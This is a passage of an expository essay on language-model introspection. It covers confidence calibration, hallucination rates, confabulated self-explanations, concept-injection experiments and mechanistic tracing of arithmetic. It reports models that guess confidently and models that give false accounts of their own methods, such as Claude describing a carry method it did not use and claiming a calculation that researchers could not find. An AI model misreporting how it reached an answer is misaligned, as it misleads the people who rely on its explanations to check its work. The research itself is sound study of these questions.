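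People's confidence seems to rely on cues too. The psychologist Asher Koriat became interested in this after an odd result in 1975. People matched pairs of foreign words, such as "chou" and "mei", with pairs of English ones, such as "beautiful" and "ugly", and got 58.1% right, a little better than chance. They also seemed to have some sense of when they were right, since 54% of the guesses they rated as wild were correct, compared with 66% of those they felt surest about.

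Koriat suspected that participants were detecting which translation most people would find appealing. In that experiment, the popular translation was usually correct. When Koriat added many words for which most people chose the wrong translation, participants were more confident in their wrong answers to those words than in their right ones.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same pattern with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat measured discrimination with a correlation between confidence and correctness, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

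| Type of question | Number | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 |

On the 13 misleading questions, the students were right 22.9% of the time but reported an average confidence of 69.2%. The scale started at 50%, so they couldn't have reported confidence as low as their accuracy. They were also more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, which the scale's lower limit doesn't explain.

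Speed is one likely cue. Students chose popular answers faster, whether or not those answers were right, and were more confident in answers they had chosen quickly. This alone doesn't show that speed caused the confidence. But in an earlier experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, showing people possible answers beforehand made them give those answers faster and with more confidence.

Another cue is consistency. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people think of several considerations and feel more confident the more these favour the same answer. Their confidence is then an estimate of how likely they would be to choose that answer again. Koriat (2011) found that confidence in perceptual judgements also depended on how popular an answer was instead of whether it was correct.

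Speed and consistency are facts about the person answering, so using them takes a little introspection. But an observer with a stopwatch could use speed just as well, and neither cue explains why the answer is right. Both are shortcuts for judging correctness, and Koriat exposed them much as Pfungst exposed the horse Clever Hans, by finding cases where the cue did not match the right answer.

### When the same evidence drives both

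Confidence can also come from the evidence that produced the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take this point from Fleming and Lau. They call such evidence *first-order evidence* and argue that it can make confidence track accuracy without a separate process that monitors the system's reasoning.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, show how this could work. Suppose someone has to decide whether a stimulus is moving left or right. They receive a noisy internal signal X, which averages −1 for leftward movement and +1 for rightward movement, with variance σ². They answer "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. If both directions are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that their answer is correct:

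confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X| / σ²))

With σ² = 1, the system answers "right" with 55% confidence when the signal is 0.1 and with 95% confidence when it is 1.5. Weak signals are more likely to point the wrong way, so incorrect answers tend to get lower confidence. The confidence is well calibrated and discriminates between correct and incorrect answers, even though the system represents only the stimulus and never its own decision.

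This system's confidence can't fall below 50%, because any signal that favoured the other answer would have changed the answer. But people often realise they have made a mistake right after responding. Fleming and Daw explain this with second-order monitoring, in which a partly separate signal helps a person evaluate their response.

A language model also has first-order evidence. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 as the next word, that probability helps determine the answer and could serve as the model's confidence in it. A model that reported the probability accurately might be well calibrated without any information about which facts or mechanisms had produced that probability.

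### How often current models guess

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A more practical question is whether models admit that they don't know an answer without a list of options.

The company Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions. Each model answers them once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate, which is a measure of how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

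guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guessing rate for GPT-6.2 Astra below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other guessing rates come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of right and wrong answers are partly calculated from other published scores.

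| Model and reasoning effort | Guessing rate | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% covers only the questions it didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. Opus guesses far more often than Carbon but also gets more questions right. When Opus gives a full answer, it is right about 79% of the time, compared with about 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon.

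Argon's guessing rate may be very low because it can tell what it knows or because it is cautious. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero even if it couldn't tell what it knew. Even LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. The rate can also vary with effort, as Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. To separate the ability to tell what it knows from caution, Artificial Analysis would need to make the models answer the questions they had declined and see how many they got right.

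These rates can change quickly between model versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On the current version, the rate worsened from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When models put a number on their confidence

Studies that ask models for a numerical confidence have produced very different results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence had excellent discrimination scores of 0.956 and 0.937. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so each error accounts for more than a tenth of a model's score. Asking about the same answers with an equivalent prompt also moved the stated confidence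 across an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers.

Meyer and colleagues also tried a measure much like Koriat's consistency cue, checking whether three more attempts gave the same answer. This was less good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.765 and 0.790. In six of the 17 errors, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer, so repeating a question doesn't expose a misconception that the model holds consistently.

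The results were much worse in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six models on guessing an author's age from their writing. Claude Fable 5 was only slightly more confident when it was right (a correlation of 0.119). DeepSeek V4 reported about 88% confidence nearly every time, so its confidence was little help in judging individual answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

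Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the contrast. A model that knows a trivia answer has strong evidence for it, whereas a writing sample may reveal little about the author's age. As Fleming and Lau point out, someone who answers at random can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. But weak evidence would only make confidence uninformative, not higher when the model is wrong. That pattern looks more like Koriat's misleading questions, where people relied on a cue that favored the wrong answer.

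Language models can be misled by who gave an answer when they judge whether it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers attributed to the user and to the model. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were attributed to the user but up to 60% when they were attributed to the model. A calibrated judge would rate an answer the same either way, because who gave it has no bearing on whether it is true.

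### Training models to report doubt

The usual way of training models to reason may make overconfidence worse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards for verifiably right answers are systematically overconfident. Such training does not encourage a model to express doubt, since a wrong answer receives the same reward however confident the model was.

Developers can change this by adding a penalty based on the Brier score, which is lowest on average when a model reports its actual chance of being right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. If it reports 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible.

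That incentive doesn't always produce useful numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also found that when models write their confidence as text, they tend to use the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training for calibration. Another training method worked better in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), where a model learned to express uncertainty about answers it had previously got wrong with confidence, without reasoning less accurately. The researchers think the original model already contained a signal of its uncertainty, and that training mainly improved how it expressed that signal as a stated confidence.

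It also matters whether a model states its confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning can depend only on the question, so it estimates whether the model can solve problems like this one. Confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the reasoning and the answer, so only then could it distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same question.

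A model doesn't need special access to its own workings to judge whether its answer is right, because an outsider can read the answer too. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Neither had an advantage in judging its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A separate predictor, trained on the records of several models, had a calibration error of 0.02 or less. These are older models, and a newer one might make better use of information about itself. But the result shows that a system can be well calibrated when judging another model's answers.

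### What calibration would reveal about self-understanding

Good calibration and discrimination together would show that a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. This is useful for deciding what to check, and it overlaps with one part of self-understanding, knowing where one's method fails. But a confidence of 90% doesn't show what method the model used, why it works, or what would make the answer wrong.

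The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose 99% of the figures that pass the office's casting-out-nines check are right, but this falls to 90% when staff begin to swap digits. A model that learned to report 99% confidence from its past record will keep doing so until somebody shows it the new errors, whereas one that understood the trick could lower its confidence once told about the swaps.

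Researchers could test for this by changing a problem in a way that affects the model's method but not the cues it might use to judge difficulty, and checking whether its confidence falls before it receives any feedback. Akimitsu's economics exam came close to such a test, since the models didn't rate the problems with red herrings as any harder. Their confidence in a finished answer might have been more sensitive to the red herrings than their difficulty ratings were.

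Passing such a test would be better evidence of self-understanding than a low calibration error, although a model could also pass if its training had included many similar changes. A model that gives the wrong figure may still understand itself. The model that knows its check misses swapped digits may not know how often the staff swap them, so it could explain why its confidence should fall without knowing whether to report 95% or 85%.

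## What would make a self-explanation a genuine report

People often find out how somebody got an answer by asking. What a model says when asked why or how it gave an answer is its *self-explanation*, and some researchers think it can never be a report of what happened inside the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the case most plainly. It comes down to this:

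1. A reply is a report of a process only if it depends on that process.
2. When someone asks a model "why?", the model builds its reply from the conversation and from the human explanations in its training data.
3. So the reply doesn't depend on the process that produced the answer, and it isn't a report.

Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to explain, and thinks it is dangerous to mistake them for explanations. New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and, when it answered that they were, treated this second output as a check on the first.

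### What a report has to depend on

The first premise is right, because a self-description can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with what it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to say so, without having inspected its own architecture. The test is whether the description depends on what it describes. The note in the program EXPLAIN had to pass this test by changing when somebody replaced the formula.

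But the premise doesn't settle how detailed a report has to be. Sarkar wants a true explanation to refer to things like training data, parameters or activations. Sarkar also points out that hardly any human explanation would meet a similar standard, since people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurons, yet they still understand one another well enough.

Suppose a model says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin "because Dallas is in Texas". This explanation claims that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, even though it doesn't mention activations. Researchers at Anthropic tested that claim on Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They found activity representing Texas before the model answered. When they replaced it with activity representing California,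 the model answered "Sacramento".

A model can give its reasons at the level of content, without describing its internal mechanism, and those reasons will still be true or false of what it did. If a model copied the number of fence posts from a stray note, "6 gaps, plus 1" is the wrong explanation of its answer.

### Where the reply comes from

The way developers train models gives the second premise good support. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* goes through the stages of training. In pre-training, a model predicts text that other people wrote, so information about its own activations would rarely help, and the word "I" in that text almost never refers to the model. If one forum user asks another what they see when they look inward, a model can continue the thread by drawing on how people write about introspection. Training on human preferences rewards replies that users like. Rewards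 for right answers might favour some self-monitoring, but a model can often find its mistakes by rereading what it wrote.

All this gives us reason to expect *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding but false account of one's own reasons, built from what is plausible. But a model may be capable of more than that, because training also creates abilities that nobody aimed for. For example, a mechanism that detects when something doesn't fit its context would help a model predict text with typos and abrupt changes of subject. According to the essay, such a mechanism would be useful, but there are several more steps between detecting something odd and representing it as a fact about oneself.

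### Stored results from earlier text

The conclusion follows only if the model can access nothing from the conversation except its words. Sarkar includes this condition, stating that if a model can't access information about how it produced an answer, its explanation can't reflect that information. However, the model can access some of that information.

As a model processes a token, the attention mechanism in each layer computes two lists of numbers from the activations there. One is a *key*, which affects how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the other is a *value*, which is what they receive from it. The program usually stores both, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When the model reaches "How did you get that?", each attention head compares the current token with the stored keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and receives:

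Σ (weight on token i × stored value for token i)

The stored values can contain intermediate results that never appeared in the text. For example, if the model represented Texas while working out the answer "Austin", a trace of that representation may remain when someone asks it to explain the answer.

Deleting the store doesn't change this, because running the same text through the same network produces the same numbers, apart from rounding. But if a service removes the written reasoning before the user's next question, the stored results for that reasoning are lost too.

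A model's access to its stored results has other limits. A layer can draw only on stored results from its own depth, so results from the last few layers are available only to the last few layers of later passes, which leaves few layers to interpret them. Each attention head also receives a weighted average, which makes counting hard. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests this may be why models did so badly in a 2024 test that asked how many tokens a text contained. GPT-4, the best of them, was right 12% of the time. The weights themselves aren't stored with these results, so a model can't look them up.

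A model may also fail to use a result that is present in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of OLMo 3 32B on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They repeated this test at several points in the model's training. Early on, a simple classifier that read the activations just before the model answered picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time. The model was right 11.1% of the time, the same rate as guessing. By the end of the training they studied, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

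*Don't Ask* (2026) found a similar gap when models rated their internal states with a number. A model could in principle use attention to look up its state from before the question, but the paper found no strong evidence that it did. The question changed the state, and the rating mostly followed the changed state.

One of Lindsey's experiments on Claude Opus 4.1 is better evidence that models sometimes use stored results. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then added Claude's internal pattern for "bread" to its activations on the text before the reply. Claude called the word an accident less often, and sometimes said it had meant it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.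 The conversation before Claude's answer had the same words each time, so the difference must have come from the model's activations.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests a more modest reading, that Claude may have checked "bread" against a stored expectation without thinking about itself. A text predictor constantly forms expectations about what comes next, and reusing them saves work. Even if this is right, Claude's reply depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the words. The sceptical argument therefore doesn't establish that a self-explanation can't be a report, though it leaves us no reason to assume that a particular one is.

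### Conditions on a report, from weak to strong

The weakest condition researchers have proposed is accuracy, and the model that calls itself a transformer meets it. The next weakest is causal dependence. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) hold that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the two.

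Comsa and Shanahan give the example of temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A model might write a sentence and infer from its rather conventional wording that the temperature is low. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the sentence and draw the same conclusion. When they asked models for a "crazy" sentence, the models often reported a high temperature even when it was low. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. Temperature is an awkward test anyway, because it is a setting of the program that picks the tokens, not part of the network.

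It can also be unclear what a report depends on. For example, training might make a model fond of risk, with a single internal representation of this preference driving both its choices and its description of itself as a risk-taker. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* treats such a common cause as an alternative to introspection, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) treat it as evidence for introspection in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They measured which trained components of a model mattered for making choices and which mattered for describing them. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't.

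Both sides have a point because they are considering different kinds of report. "I like risk" describes a lasting preference, and if the representation of that preference causes the model to write the sentence, the sentence depends on what it describes. "I chose this bet because of the large prize" describes one decision. To be a report, it has to depend on what happened in that decision, and a background cause shared by the decision and the explanation doesn't ensure this.

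Song and colleagues propose a stronger condition, *privileged access*, which is the ability to learn about oneself in a way that an equally capable outsider with the same data cannot. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than any outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Binder and colleagues (2024) test for this by asking whether a model predicts its own answers better than a second model trained on those answers. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the comparison stricter by using a second model with nearly identical knowledge.

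Singh and colleagues put privileged access in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If t is the text, h is the model's activations and y is the fact it has to report, they require:

I(t; y) to be low, and I(h; y) to be high

Singh and colleagues used this to criticise an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, models saw sentences labelled according to the models' own activations and learned to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do about as well from the input alone, without any of the model's later processing. When they redefined the labels so that these no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

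No ordinary run of a model can meet the condition if we read it literally. Once training has fixed the weights, the text determines every activation, and therefore y. Someone with a copy of the network could work out y by running the text through it. The condition therefore makes sense only for an observer who can't do that, or would find it too expensive, which is why Song and colleagues' mention of cost matters. The condition can hold literally only if something other than the text affects the activations, such as a researcher who changes them.

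Singh and colleagues don't think privileged access is enough either. A model that labels a film review as positive gets the label from its own activations, but nobody would call that introspection. They require a *second-order process*, a computation whose input represents another computation in the same system. This process should be able to fail separately from the first-order computation, whose failure gives a wrong answer. If only the second-order process fails, the model might give a right answer with misplaced confidence.

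Lindsey similarly requires a model to recognise something about its own state. Suppose someone stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but the model said it without recognising anything about its own state.

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets out three conditions that overlap with Lindsey's four.

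| Requirement | Lindsey | Li |
|---|---|---|
| The description is correct | accuracy | self-consistency |
| It depends on what it describes | grounding | causality, in both directions |
| The model has an advantage or a route that outsiders lack | internality | privileged access |
| The model represents its own state as such | metacognitive representation | not required |

Lindsey's internality condition concerns how a model learns about its own state, and rules out learning about it by reading its own earlier output. Li's privileged access condition requires the model to outperform another model that has the same resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. A model whose internal way of learning about its state worked badly could meet Lindsey's condition but fail Li's.

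Li also wants causality to run both ways. If developers train a medical model to say that it ignores patients' own suggestions, the model should start ignoring them. That would be useful, but a self-explanation can be a report without it, just as a thermometer reports a room's temperature even though moving its needle doesn't warm the room.

Accuracy and causal dependence are enough to make a self-explanation a report. Privileged access determines whether asking the model is any better than examining it from outside. Self-understanding requires something closer to the last row of the table, because a system that grasps its own method has to represent that method somehow.

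### People also get their own reasons wrong

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often fail the weakest of these conditions. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right several times as often as the one on the far left, but said they had chosen based on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

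In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The reasons they gave were that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to guess the same reasons participants gave, and concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about why people do things. In Song and colleagues' terms, the participants had no privileged access to the causes of their choices.

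Nisbett and Wilson's results show that a person can sincerely give a false reason and feel no difference from giving a true one. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that hardly anyone would suspect. The results therefore weaken any argument that because models sometimes confabulate, they can't explain themselves.

Some philosophers think that people's knowledge of their own minds is indirect even when it is accurate. Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same abilities they use to interpret others. Alex Byrne argues that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. For example, people consider the weather to find out whether they believe it will rain.

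*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains some of the models' successes in this way. Asked whether it would say that Lincoln was the 14th president, a model only needs to consider whether he was. The essay takes this as a reason to deny that the model is introspecting, but on Byrne's view this is a normal way for people to know what they believe. The method works less well for explaining why a model would give an answer. A model can learn what it would answer by thinking about Lincoln, but not whether it would be recalling the fact or working it out from a list of presidents.

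Whether an accurate but inferred self-explanation counts as a report depends on what the model inferred it from. Suppose a model rereads its written reasoning, finds the line where it added 1 for the last fence post, and correctly says that this is how it got 7. The explanation depends on the process that led to the answer, because that process also produced the line. It can be part of the model's self-understanding. But a human reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the same line, so the explanation deserves no extra trust for coming from the model.

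If the model instead infers from how people usually solve such problems that it added 1, its explanation may be just as accurate. But it would have given the same explanation if it had copied the answer from a note, so the explanation isn't a report.

### Inserting a concept

Concept injection tests for dependence directly, by changing a model's internal state while leaving the text alone. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation pushes it towards the concept:

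new activations = old activations + strength × pattern for "bread"

Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Each injected pattern represented one of 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the word correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the word. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

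Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether to inject, and a model says "yes" to 20% of injections and never says it otherwise. A "yes" then makes an injection certain, but after a "no" the chance of an injection is still 44%. A perfect detector would provide one bit of information about the coin toss, and this model provides about 0.11. The text provides none, because it is the same whether or not an injection took place. The model therefore has some privileged access, but not much.

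A model is likely to say "bread" after somebody has pushed it towards bread, so the "yes" is the more interesting part of its answer. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that the push might also cause the "yes", since agreeing that there is an injected thought lets the model talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about bread without saying "yes", but it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. The injected patterns also didn't make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions.

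*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" most often. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

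They also found that the models named the right concept much less often if the injection stopped before the reply began, which suggests that many correct names came from the injection continuing during the reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Some of the "yes" replies are doubtful too. With one combination of layer and strength, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it said "yes" to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the result.

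Singh and colleagues asked whether models can tell an internal change from an odd input. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the text that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often called this an internal injection when the only other option was "no change". When the models could also answer that the text had been changed, Llama performed close to chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is irregular.

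Singh and colleagues' result shows that these models don't identify where an irregularity comes from. The text in Lindsey's experiment was the same with and without the injection, so the result doesn't show that detection there came from the text. Strange instructions also produce strange activations, so a mechanism that monitored activations could well react to both the instructions and the injections. They couldn't test Claude, which did best in Lindsey's experiments, because outsiders can't alter its activations.

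### A circuit that says "no" by default

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how detection works in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers found a set of features, or patterns of activity, that make the model answer "no" by default, which they call gates. A very large number of other features each respond to disturbances in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can do one without the other.

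The model also detects more than it reports. Weakening its trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model's denial that anything has happened may reflect how its developers trained it to respond more than what it can detect.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found related evidence of separate roles for different attention heads when smaller models had to say which of ten words the researchers had disturbed. One group of heads affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different word, the models tended to name that word.

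Zou and colleagues argue that detecting anomalies can be a form of introspection. They count a report as introspective if the model detects a change in its own activations and the report depends on that change by an internal route. Singh and colleagues reply to Macar's team that such a circuit could still be first-order, since it responds to unusual activity without representing it *as* the model's own. Zou's and Singh's teams could both accept every measurement so far, so they disagree largely about what to call the ability. The circuits make some reports depend on internal states, but this doesn't show that a model understands anything about those states.

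Rubin and colleagues give another reason for caution. Their classifier found the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 11% by chance. Their disturbances were four times as large as a typical activation and left traces almost everywhere. A model that can detect such a trace may not be able to detect anything subtler.

### From noticing a concept to explaining an answer

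To report why it answered "Austin", a model would have to pick out its representation of Texas, name it correctly, and recognise that it led to the answer and wasn't just present at the time. To understand why the answer was right, the model would also need to know that looking up the state and then its capital is a sound way to answer the question.

Concept injection tests only the first two of these abilities, and in conditions unlike normal use. Models detect an injected concept because it doesn't fit the context. When a model answers a question correctly in the normal way, a concept like Texas does fit, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would find nothing. A model could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to explain how it reached any of its correct answers.

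A model can also name one of its internal states correctly without identifying what that state does. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, a tool from Anthropic in which one network describes a model's activations in English and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. A description can contain enough information to identify the activations but be wrong about their role. Similarly, a model might correctly say that it had been "thinking about Texas" even though it had recalled the answer from a quiz.

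Lindsey's experiment with the unrelated word comes closest to a report about causes, because Claude used an earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say "bread". But when the inserted pattern led Claude to accept the word as its own, Claude invented a reason why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was that Lindsey had inserted the pattern.

A more direct test would compare two ways of reaching the same right answer in the same words. Using the fence problem with the stray note, researchers could confirm that the model copies the note by changing the 7 to an 8 and checking that the answer changes too. They could then block the model's attention to the original note while it answers, so that it has to calculate, and restore its attention before asking how it got 7. The blocked and unblocked runs would contain the same conversation and differ only in the stored results.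 If the model's explanation cited the note in the unblocked run and calculation in the blocked one, it would depend on what the model had done. If the explanation was the same both times, it would be false for at least one run.

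## How well models explain their own answers without special training

In a few experiments, researchers already knew a good deal about how a model got its answer before they asked it to explain. None of the models had been trained to describe their own methods, so the results show how well models can do this with ordinary training alone.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. They found two paths working in parallel inside the model:

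- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixed the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a memorised fact, that such a sum ends in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by up to four and still lead to the right sum.

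The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. Part of this explanation is close to the truth, because the model did use a memorised fact about 6 + 9. But the paths the researchers found include no carrying, and the explanation leaves out the estimate.

The team traced the paths by building a *replacement model*, which imitates Claude using 30 million features that people can often interpret. They mapped which features influenced which others, and checked what the addition features respond to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The map is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing the features in Claude itself.

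When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. The school method could also give that answer, since 39 + 59 = 98. The size estimate is better evidence that Claude used a different method, because the school method never produces an estimate.

Claude also uses the same mechanism outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which was 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. So Claude can apply its method in unfamiliar settings, even though it described a different method when asked.

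### What the researchers couldn't see

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Claude might therefore also carry the 1 in a part of the computation that the method missed.

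Studies of other models leave this possibility open. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of looking inside models, searched a Llama model for a representation of the carried 1. It seemed to find one on test sums where the tens digit always changed along with the carry, but the result disappeared on random sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models process different digit positions largely independently, and suggests that separate mechanisms handle carrying. Some models may carry in some form, but neither study found the sequence of steps that Claude described.

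The team also traced what produced the "95" but not what produced the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a cause, the model may have ignored that cause while explaining or used it without mentioning it, and the text can be the same either way. So we don't know whether the addition features affected Claude's explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues think the account was wrong because models learn to add and to explain addition in different ways. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learns to add without writing out steps as training adjusts its weights to produce right answers. The resulting method need not match the one in the explanations.

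### Describing how to add

Perhaps Claude was explaining how to add in general rather than how it got its answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that a model asked "why?" justifies its answer in terms of the subject matter instead of tracing its own mechanism.

But Claude could have given a much more accurate account in equally simple terms, such as "I estimated about 92 and knew the sum ended in 5". The question was also about how the model got the answer, and Claude answered in the first person ("I added") rather than giving general instructions ("you add").

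Still, many people who ask "how did you get that?" want a way to check the answer, and the addition method taught in school gives them one. A single exchange can't show whether the model interpreted the question this way. Researchers could ask separately how someone should add the numbers and how the model itself added them, noting that its method might be unusual. If the model described the school method both times, a misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

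This defence doesn't work when a model claims to have done a particular calculation. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, and the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have calculated the answer, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. Their tools miss a lot, so not finding a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

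### Tasks learned in a single forward pass

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) takes another approach, using tasks that leave a model few ways to succeed. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to solve four tasks in a single forward pass, without written reasoning:

- **Sorting.** The model puts four to eight numbers in increasing order.
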